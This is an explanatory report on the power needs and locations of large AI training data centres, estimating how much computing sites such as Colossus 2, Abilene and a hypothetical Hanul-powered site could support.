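# Where large AI training happens, and how much concentrated power sources decide it

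## What does a large AI training site need, and why does its power supply matter?

A large AI training site is a group of data centre buildings full of specialised chips that work together to produce or improve an AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits. In November 2026 it covered 96 sites, which together had 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of operating capacity for computing hardware. The largest had just over 1 GW, roughly as much power as San Diego needs.

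Few places can deliver that much power to one new customer. A state or company with a big dam, nuclear station, gas field or wind base may therefore have an advantage in AI, depending on what else a site needs and whether training has to happen in one place.

### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, chips process a batch of data, calculate how to change each parameter to improve the model slightly, make those changes, and repeat with the next batch. The first stage, pretraining, uses very large amounts of text and other data. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Running the trained model for users is called inference.

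The computing work of both training a model and answering a question is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that recent leading training runs took around 10²⁶ FLOP and that a single chatbot answer takes around 10¹⁴. One training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion answers.

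The two kinds of work also differ in where they can run. One user's answer does not depend on another's, so a company can spread inference over as many sites as it likes. In pretraining, the chips have to combine their results every few seconds, so developers have preferred to keep them close together. Rollouts need far less communication between chips. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs.

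### What goes into a site

The chips come in cabinets called racks. A common type, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 chips. It draws about 132 kilowatts, more than a hundred American homes use. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Air alone cannot carry that much heat away. Liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, absorbs their heat and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers or large chillers with fans. The towers and chillers usually stand around the buildings or on their roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives three signs that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images: this cooling equipment, rows of backup generators (usually diesel), and a substation that brings in power from the grid.

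A large site also needs land and labour. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres and had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. The builder also needs permits for construction, water and air pollution, and the grid operator has to agree to the connection. The generators alone normally require an air pollution permit.

Fibre-optic cable carries data in and out, but distance from users matters little. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. A developer can therefore put a training site almost anywhere with enough power.

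### What a power figure counts

Announcements often give a site's power in megawatts without specifying what the figure measures. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and at peak it is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. AI chips account for only about 40% of facility power in Epoch AI's breakdown, because the processors, switches and other equipment around them also draw power. These figures all describe capacity, and average consumption is usually 60–80% of the maximum.

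A power station's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce. Its spare capacity is the part of that maximum a new customer could use, which can be much smaller. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland runs only when local demand peaks and generates about 2% of what it could over a year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that the plant has roughly 800 MW to spare. A nuclear station of the same size that already sells its output around the clock would have almost none, unless someone diverted power from its existing customers.

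Spare capacity also varies by the hour. Grids need enough equipment to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. One US study found that grids could supply about 76 GW of new data centres if those centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, making the cuts when the grid is most strained.

### From megawatts to FLOP

Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical training run on 10 GW of facility power. It assumed that each GB200 rack draws 132 kW, then added 10% for other computing equipment and multiplied by 1.35 for cooling and losses, which gives about 196 kW per rack. At that rate, 10 GW supports around 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips, and 1 GW supports a tenth as many.

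A rack's peak speed is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so 5,100 racks reach about 1.8 × 10²¹. No training run gets the full benefit of that speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Epoch AI assumes that 30% of it becomes useful training arithmetic. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

1.8 × 10²¹ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

| | 10 GW of facility power | 1 GW of facility power |
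|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 51,000 | 5,100 |
| Chips | 3.7 million | 370,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 9.3 million | 930,000 |
| Peak speed, FLOP per second | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| FLOP in 100 days at 30% | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. The unit lets us compare sites that use different hardware. Epoch AI sets it at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that Epoch believes most leading training runs use. Some other sources count 16-bit operations, which the same chip performs at about half the rate, so FLOP totals for the same hardware can differ by a factor of two between sources.

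The conversion closely matches figures from a real site. Abilene has 824 MW of operating IT power and about 1.02 million H100e, or 1.24 million per gigawatt of IT power, compared with 1.25 million in the worked example. But the ratio depends heavily on the type of chip. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses the company's own Trainium chips, gets only about 0.8 million H100e per gigawatt.

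The result also depends on the assumed share of peak speed. Past runs achieved between 17% and 55%, which would put the 1 GW result between 2.7 and 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One hundred days is a fairly ordinary length for a training run, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that many runs were already longer.

The largest training run with a public estimate in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A 1 GW site could do roughly ten times that in 100 days. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes a little under a year and a half. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if the trend has held, a record run at the end of 2026 would need about 1 GW for 100 days.

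### Why the wait matters more than the price

Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that a large AI training site has a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works account for the other $12 billion. The total is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

Electricity costs little compared with these sums. Epoch AI also estimates that a typical US site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, with the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. It assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and a 14% overhead for cooling and losses, which implies an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. Tripling the electricity price would raise the yearly cost by only about 14%.

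Delay is much more expensive. On the same model's assumptions, $26 billion of servers and networking costs about $6.2 billion a year whether or not it runs. Each month that the chips are idle for lack of power therefore wastes about $500 million, nearly as much as a year of electricity costs. A developer can avoid some of that loss by taking delivery of its chips later, but then it also trains its model later and may fall behind its rivals.

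Companies seem willing to pay more to get power sooner. When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site, as described in Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Other developers buy small turbines derived from jet engines. These can cost over 50% more than larger, more efficient turbines, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, while the larger ones take 36 to 48 months.

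Large data centres can be built much faster than new power plants can be connected to the grid. The median new US power plant waited under 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projected dates.

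People disagree about how much power shortages slow AI down. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that shortages will delay US projects by months rather than years, because companies that already spend so much on chips will pay for ways around the queue for grid connections. That seems right for sites of about a gigawatt, since several companies have found and powered sites of that size.

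Much larger sites may be harder to power. John Ketchum, head of the largest US utility, NextEra, said in 2024 that some places could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would take "some work". If trends continue, a record training run could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The largest US power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a nameplate capacity of about 7 GW. Total national generation would also limit some countries sooner than others. Data centres drawing 30 GW would use about 2.5% of China's average generation, 5% of America's and 90% of Britain's.

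If a concentrated power source gives its owner an edge, it is probably because it makes a lot of power available soon in one place. Cheap electricity alone matters little to someone who has spent $26 billion on hardware.

### The scenario that posed the question

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, put this into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland and three others to forecast one way AI might develop. It features two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Its dates and quantities are guesses, and several of the dates have passed.

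In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing, or 3 million H100e, in mid-2026. The government begins to nationalise AI research and creates a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan, a very large nuclear power station on the east coast. A group led by DeepCent now uses almost half of the country's AI computing, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone. By February 2027 the zone holds 40% of China's computing. In their footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate this at 2 million H100e and 2 GW of power, growing to 5 million H100e and 4 GW later in 2027.

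OpenBrain instead spreads its computing across several campuses (groups of neighbouring data centre buildings) in the United States. In late 2025 these have 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW of power, and $100 billion has already been spent on them. Fibre worth billions of dollars connects the campuses, so they work almost as if they were next door to each other. By the end of 2026 the company needs 6 GW. In February 2027 it still has twice as much computing power as DeepCent.

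One footnote suggests that chips limit China's zone more than power from the nuclear station does. When China sets up the zone, it has enough power there for the largest single cluster in the world, but it is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it. Even then, one or two American companies would have more computing capacity across their scattered networks. China's hardware also does less computing per watt. The zone gets 2 million H100e out of 2 GW, while OpenBrain got 2.5 million from the same amount of power more than a year earlier.

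The scenario also treats a single owner and a single place as one thing, though neither requires the other. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, assumes that China has 15% of the world's computing and pools two-thirds of it in one national effort. That would give the effort 10% of the world's computing, against 15–20% for the leading American project. Such pooling requires a government that can direct companies, but it could happen without moving any chips. In the scenario, the Chinese companies at first share only ideas, but by the end of 2026 they are also dividing tasks among each other's data centres.

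The zone does offer protection. In the scenario, China cuts the zone's outside connections, and American cyberattacks fail to do serious damage there. OpenBrain has to keep fast links open between its campuses, and according to the scenario's footnotes, eavesdroppers might be able to access the cables or their junctions.

That leaves three questions. Does a concentrated power source give a state or company an advantage in training AI, given the chips it can get? Could anyone hide a site this large, when its cooling equipment is outdoors and thousands of people are building it? And can a network of distant campuses do the same work as one large site? If so, a rival without a power plant as large as Tianwan or Grand Coulee would lose very little.

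## Where are the largest AI sites today, and why are they there?

The five largest AI data centres now operating are all in the United States. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, was running entirely on its owner's gas turbines in May 2026.

### The ranking

In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW of operating IT power. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still had New Carlisle in first place with 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. The newer ranking is:

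| Site | Chip owner | Known users | Operating IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

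SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Cursor makes a coding tool.

Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three sites is uncertain. The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer than some others because SpaceX disclosed the number of chips in a stock market filing, and multiplying that number by the power each chip needs is more reliable than counting cooling fans in a satellite image.

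The database now has 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or older sites, since the database focuses on sites of at least 100 MW that opened in 2024 or later.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Those shares come from customs records, which can miss smuggled chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

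### How fast single sites are growing

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Capacity grows faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest site in September 2024 was Colossus 1, also in Memphis, with 100,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has almost 15 times as many, which fits a seven-month doubling time.

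The planned sites are large but fall short of that trend. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. It expects 1,925 MW at New Carlisle, 1,750 MW at an OpenAI site in New Mexico and 1,632 MW at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, all in 2028, and 1,531 MW at Colossus 2 in 2027. If the record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would pass 4 GW by mid-2028, nearly twice what Epoch AI expects at Fairwater Wisconsin. A developer could still start something bigger, but Colossus 2 took about 16 months to go from land clearing to 946 MW, and New Carlisle took about two years to reach 1 GW, so the growth of single sites may slow.

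These projections only include projects that have started construction and have a good chance of completion. Announcements are much less reliable. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects developers to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power. The institute, which advises data centre operators, concludes that developers will use about 25% of the power in their plans. That may be a little too low, because the calculation leaves out the power used by sites that open at less than full size. But even projects under construction can stall, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025.

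### Four sites and their power

SpaceXAI brought its own power generation to Colossus 2. It began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 239 MW of operating IT power by October 2025, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June.

The turbines stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the company bought the site of a former power station. The site already had transmission lines, but the company had to supply the generators. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reported about 59 turbines there in May 2026, with a total capacity of roughly 1.3 GW. Power lines carried their output to the data centre, which had no utility supply.

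Epoch AI suggests that SpaceXAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. State regulators there exempt trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law treats such turbines as stationary, and in April 2026 it sued with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Earthjustice, another environmental group. The turbines had given SpaceXAI power quickly, but in May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, which could have stopped the site. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

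The older Colossus 1 suggests that turbines can be temporary. Aerial photographs once showed 35 turbines there, but by May 2026 Cleanview could find only 12, and the site appeared to have 300 MW of grid power.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes OpenAI's Abilene site as using a mix of on-site gas and grid electricity, some of it from local wind farms. The first 147 MW took thirteen months to come online, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site. Since Microsoft was willing to build there, a shortage of power probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason.

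Amazon's New Carlisle site was 1,200 acres (about 5 square kilometres) of Indiana farmland. Construction began in September 2024, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), and the site had its first computing capacity in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon plans around 30 buildings and 2.2 GW, according to Weise and Metz's *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. The 2.2 GW figure is consistent with the 1,925 MW of planned IT power if it includes cooling and losses. Glenn K. Lockwood, an engineer who publishes notes on AI supercomputers, calls the site "natural gas-fired" but doesn't specify whether the gas burns on site or in power stations elsewhere on the grid. New Carlisle is therefore better evidence about land and construction speed than about power.

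Meta's Hyperion site, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will depend on new power stations. The utility Entergy Louisiana is building ten gas-fired plants to serve it, according to TensorFeed, a website that compiles figures on AI infrastructure. Meta has announced up to 5 GW there, with a first phase of 1.5 GW by late 2027. None of it was operating in mid-2026.

None of these four developers appears to have relied on the spare output of a large existing power station. At Colossus 2, Abilene and Hyperion, either the developer or a utility added gas generation. Gas turbines, unlike dams, can go almost anywhere with a large enough pipeline, so developers in a country with plenty of gas can more easily do without a concentrated power source.

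### Why speed decides the location

A developer that wants grid power usually has to wait for a connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compiled waiting times from the International Energy Agency and local reports. They found waits of one to three years for the United States as a whole, but up to seven in northern Virginia, five to seven in the United Kingdom and up to ten in the Netherlands.

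Part of the delay comes from equipment shortages. A grid needs transformers to convert between the high voltages of long-distance lines and the lower voltages that customers use. In North America, large transformers now take more than two years to arrive on average, up from one year before the pandemic. The United States has also built fewer transmission lines, about 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016. As a result, a region can have enough power stations and still be unable to deliver a gigawatt to a particular site.

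On-site generation avoids much of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that US developers need one to two years to obtain it, and that it can bring a data centre online at least a year sooner. Meta, for example, plans 400 MW of on-site generation in Ohio. But developers also have to wait for turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028.

On-site power also costs more than grid power in most places, because the owner must buy backup turbines and batteries. The gas turbines pollute the air, which creates permit problems and local opposition. Most operators therefore treat on-site gas as temporary, until they get a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it works well for hundreds of megawatts but would be difficult for the largest sites. Colossus 2 suggests that this view is too cautious for a site of around 1 GW, at least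 if the owner is willing to install dozens of turbines and fight the resulting lawsuits. Nobody has yet shown that it works at 5 GW.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare the cost of delay with other costs. It covers a new 100 MW data centre with Nvidia GB200 chips, funded from the owner's own cash. The model calculates the present value of the site's expected profits over twelve years plus the value of the business at the end. It assumes customers pay $10 per hour for each GB200 unit and use 70% of the capacity. The US results average two cases, one with a grid connection and one with temporary on-site turbines.

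The data centre is worth about $10 billion under these assumptions. Various changes would reduce that value:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million |

So a company should be willing to pay more than double the usual electricity price to start a year earlier. This roughly agrees with the earlier estimate for idle hardware, which is about $620 million a year for 100 MW.

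The ordering deserves more trust than the exact figures. In the model, a six-month delay costs $353 million, the next six months add $190 million, and the six after that add $334 million. It is hard to see why the middle period should add so much less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also put more weight on the trends than on any single number.

The result also depends on strong demand. At full capacity, the data centre starts out earning nearly $200 million a month, and much of the cost of delay comes from receiving that money later. If the price of computing fell sharply, delay would cost less and electricity would matter more. The modelled data centre, at 100 MW, is also less than a tenth of the size of Colossus 2. A larger site may face a longer wait, and its owner may care more about training a model before its rivals than about rental income. I expect both to make speed more valuable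 for the largest developers, but the model doesn't test this.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also used the model to compare ten countries. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second for overall value, behind the Emirates, and would drop to fifth if its projects took a year longer.

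A developer that needs five years to connect to a dam with cheap electricity would probably do better with gas turbines that arrive in two years.

### Distance from users

Distance from users matters even less for training than for inference, because no user is waiting for a reply. Developers can therefore train models wherever they can get power soonest. The finished model has to be sent elsewhere, but a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take only 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Even a much slower transfer would add little to a training run that lasts months.

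Epoch AI covers 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. It notes that many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fibre networks in the Midwest and South.

### How much more the United States can host

*How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Janosov, 2026) estimates that the contiguous United States could host a total of 24–78 GW of hyperscale (very large) data centres, or 26–106 GW with a second statistical method.

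Janosov divided the country into 4,348 hexagons and identified 40 that already contain hyperscale data centres, mostly by looking for at least 20 MW of demand. To find similar hexagons, Janosov gave each one a score for power infrastructure, such as nearby transmission lines, substations and power stations, and another for its environment, including heat, flood risk and terrain. Only the lower score counts, so a cool climate can't make up for a missing transmission line. Janosov then multiplied the area of the suitable hexagons by the power density of existing sites and added current capacity.

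This method works poorly for the sites that companies are building now. The 40 reference hexagons use 4.5–5 GW in total, an average of about 125 MW or less each. Colossus 2 has ten times that average in IT power. If new campuses are much denser than the old ones, the same land can host far more capacity than the study estimates.

The low end of Janosov's range also looks too low already. Epoch AI's 99 sites have about 20.4 GW of facility power and cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If 72% of the world total is in the United States, American AI capacity is roughly 32 GW. Janosov measures average use, which is usually 60–80% of capacity, so the comparable figure is 19–26 GW. AI alone would therefore use close to the study's minimum, which also includes data centres that do other work.

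Janosov also assumes that future sites will resemble past ones, and leaves out future grid expansion. Yet Colossus 2 was built with its own power generation, and a utility is building new power stations for Hyperion. The study may also overrate some hexagons, because it measures how close they are to power lines and stations, which may have no spare capacity for a new customer.

The paper gives the area of each hexagon as about 25 square kilometres, which can't be right, because 4,348 hexagons of that size would cover little more than 1% of the contiguous United States. The mistake may not affect the results, since it would cancel out if Janosov used the same area to calculate both power density and suitable land. Still, the range is best read as an estimate of how much would fit if developers kept building the way they used to, not as a physical limit on AI sites.

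### Training or inference?

Outsiders know very little about how much training happens at each site. Epoch AI warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several customers. The agreements between AI developers and the cloud companies that own the chips are often secret. Colossus 2 has at least three users, and SpaceXAI rents part of the site to Anthropic. The largest site in the ranking therefore may not host the largest training run.

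Company totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half. Google says about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. None of these figures separates training from inference at a particular site.

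Developers differed in how much they relied on one place. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, of which about 250,000, or 15%, were at Abilene. Anthropic probably had at least a million, with just under half at New Carlisle. xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, of which about 550,000 were at its two Memphis sites. xAI's computing was the most concentrated and the smallest in total, though xAI was also the youngest of the three companies.

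## How much computing can one power source support?

The largest power stations produce several times as much power as the largest AI sites need. The Three Gorges Dam in China has a nameplate capacity of 22.5 GW and generated 10.9 GW on average in 2025. Colossus 2 needs about 1.7 GW of facility power at its peak, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site planned for 2028, would need about 3 GW. But most large stations already have customers for nearly all of their output, so a new data centre can take only a small part of it unless other customers get less.

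### The largest power sources

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A station that runs at 1 GW all year produces 8.76 TWh.

| Power source | Type | Nameplate capacity | Yearly output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gorges, China | Hydro | 22.5 GW | 95.7 TWh (2025) | 10.9 GW |
| Talatan, China | Solar | 21 GW | over 18 TWh | about 2 GW |
| Baihetan, China | Hydro | 16 GW | 60.1 TWh (2025) | 6.9 GW |
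| Itaipu, Brazil and Paraguay | Hydro | 14 GW | 67.1 TWh (2024) | 7.6 GW |
| Jiuquan, China | Wind | 10 GW (planned in 2009) | about 22 TWh (estimate) | about 2.5 GW |
| Jebel Ali, Dubai | Gas | 9.5 GW | at most 84 TWh | at most 9.5 GW |
| Hanul, South Korea | Nuclear | 8.7 GW | 62.0 TWh (2024) | 7.1 GW |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan | Nuclear | 8.2 GW (1.3 GW operating) | 9.5 TWh (expected) | 1.1 GW |

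The output figures for the two Chinese dams come from *Announcement on Electricity Generation in 2025* (2026) by China Yangtze Power, which operates them. The capacity figures come from Xinhua (2023), the state news agency, for Three Gorges and from S&P Global for Baihetan. For Itaipu, the capacity comes from Business Moment and the output from Rádio Cultura Foz's *Dados da Itaipu apontam que a usina fechou 2024* (2025). The Hanul figures are totals for the eight reactors in World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Reactors in South Korea*. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which has a capacity of 8,212 MW according to AcademicJobs, is often called the largest nuclear station, but Hanul is larger if its two newest reactors are included.

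Dubai Media Office's *DEWA achieves Guinness World Records title* gives Jebel Ali's capacity. The output in the table is what the station would produce running continuously at full capacity.

The wind and solar figures are the least reliable. *Talatan Solar Park*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the park's capacity as 21 GW in March 2026, but other reports put it nearer 17 GW, and the output figure may date from when the park was smaller. Construction at Jiuquan began in 2009, according to China Services Info's *Gansu embraces green future with wind power dominance* (2024). The whole of Gansu province, which includes Jiuquan, had 30 GW of operating wind power by October 2024. The estimate for Jiuquan assumes that its wind farms produce a quarter of their nameplate capacity on average, which is typical for China. Both bases are clusters of many separate plants, so a data centre would need lines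 to collect their power.

The five largest AI sites planned for 2028 or earlier would have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power. With cooling and losses, they would need 11–13 GW at peak. Running at the usual 60–80% of capacity, they would consume 7–10 GW on average, slightly less than the average output of the Three Gorges Dam.

### Why a data centre gets much less than nameplate

A dam's output depends on the season. Three Gorges averaged 6.9 GW in the first quarter of 2025 and 16.2 GW in the third, based on China Yangtze Power's *Announcement on Electricity Generation in the half year of 2025* (2025) and *Electricity Generation in 2025 Q3* (2025). A developer that installed enough chips to use all the summer power would have to idle more than half of them in winter. It would probably do better to size the site for the dry season and leave the summer surplus to other customers.

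Output also varies between years. Three Gorges generated 79% more in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, which implies an average of 6.5 GW in the earlier quarter. A severe drought cut Itaipu's 2024 output to 20% below the previous year's and 35% below the 2016 record.

Nuclear stations are steadier, but reactors must stop for refuelling and repairs. Hanul produced 81% of its theoretical maximum in 2024, and its individual reactors ranged from 67% to 96%. Each reactor stops for planned maintenance about every 18 months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Core Power Base for the Age of AI and Data Centers*. A station with eight reactors can stagger these stops, but a data centre that relied on one reactor would lose its whole supply whenever that reactor stopped.

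Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is an extreme case, with less than a sixth of its nameplate capacity in operation for reasons unrelated to engineering limits on output. Unit 6 returned to commercial operation in April 2026 (Dalton, 2026, *Japan's Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*). The US government's energy statistics agency expects it to produce 9.5 TWh a year and puts the restart of Unit 7 in 2029–2030 (EIA, 2026). The operator has not decided what to do with the other five reactors and may decommission two of them (American Nuclear Society, 2026, *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6*).

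A data centre beside a power station also needs backup power for when the station fails. Diesel generators can cover short interruptions, but US air pollution rules impose major permit requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that threshold within a few hours. For longer outages, the owner needs spare turbines or a grid connection, and getting a grid connection means joining the queue that a site beside a power station might otherwise have avoided.

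Wind and solar power need the most backup. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimated that batteries able to run a 5 GW site for ten hours would cost over $5 billion. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told Bye that relying on wind, sun and batteries wasn't yet feasible. The batteries' limited duration now looks like a bigger problem than their price, which would add only about 4% to the roughly $150 billion cost of a 5 GW site. Ten hours of storage covers a night but not a week of cloud or still air, so the site would still need enough other generation to run without any wind or sun. Talatan has some backup from the Longyangxia Dam beside it, which can hold back water by day and release it at night.

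Some of China's wind and solar power goes to waste. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* reports that wind and solar output per unit of capacity fell sharply in the first quarter of 2026, and that coal and gas generation rose by 4% despite record additions of wind and solar. A data centre near the wind and solar plants could use some of the wasted power, but the waste happens when there is plenty of wind or sun, so the data centre would need another source the rest of the time.

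### Who already uses the power

Existing customers usually account for the largest deduction. The Itaipu dam supplied about 6% of Brazil's electricity and 80% of Paraguay's in 2024. According to The Asunción Times' *Itaipú's 2025 Mid-Term Report*, a treaty gives each country an equal right to the power, and Paraguay sells what it doesn't need to Brazil. Paraguay used about 21 TWh of its 33.5 TWh share in 2024. The remaining 12.5 TWh averages about 1.4 GW, a tenth of the dam's nameplate capacity. Paraguay could in principle redirect that power to data centres, but Brazil would have to replace it.

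Bye notes that large electricity users sign long contracts, so most existing power already has a buyer. A data centre can try to buy out those contracts, but regulators may object. According to Bye, US regulators blocked Amazon's attempt to buy a data centre site with a contract for nearly 1 GW from a nearby nuclear station.

A new power station has no existing customers to displace. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. By April 2026, it listed two planned OpenAI sites that would be powered entirely by on-site gas, one of 2.0 GW in Texas and one of 2.2 GW in New Mexico. Neither had any operating capacity yet, and both were due in late 2028.

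*Betting big on data centers* (Martos, 2026) counted 252 GW of gas-fired capacity in development in the United States, more than a third of it intended to power data centres on site. The count includes projects that companies have only announced. Turbines are scarce, and an executive at one large manufacturer said in July 2026 that delivery times had reached five years (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). A developer that has not ordered turbines may therefore find an existing power station more attractive than it was two years ago, even if the developer has to pay other customers to give up their power.

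### A worked example: the Hanul nuclear station

Hanul has six reactors of just under 1 GW each and two newer ones, Shin Hanul 1 and 2, of about 1.4 GW each. Suppose a data centre could take all of the station's power and had to keep running with the two largest reactors off, one for refuelling and the other because of a fault.

8.7 − 1.4 − 1.4 = 5.9 GW of facility power

5.9 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 4.5 GW of IT power

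4.5 × 1.24 million ≈ 5.6 million H100e

The second step allows for cooling and losses, and the third uses the ratio of computing capacity to IT power at Abilene. The result is nearly four times the size of Colossus 2 and more than a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 20 million H100e. The buildings and hardware would cost about $170 billion.

But the operator already sends Hanul's electricity to factories and data centres around Seoul. The Shin Hanul 1 reactor alone generated 8.8 TWh in 2025, equal to about 18% of Seoul's consumption. If the government diverted a quarter of the 5.9 GW, it would have to replace roughly that reactor's output. The diverted power could support about 1.4 million H100e, almost as many as Colossus 2 has.

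A data centre that took only the electricity other customers couldn't use would be tiny. The Energy Industry Times reports that South Korea lost 163 GWh of output in the first half of 2024 because transmission lines were full. That is an average of 37 MW, which would have supported only about 35,000 H100e even if all of it had come from Hanul.

| Power available to the data centre | Facility power | IT power | H100e |
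|---|---|---|---|
| Full nameplate capacity | 8.7 GW | 6.7 GW | 8.3 million |
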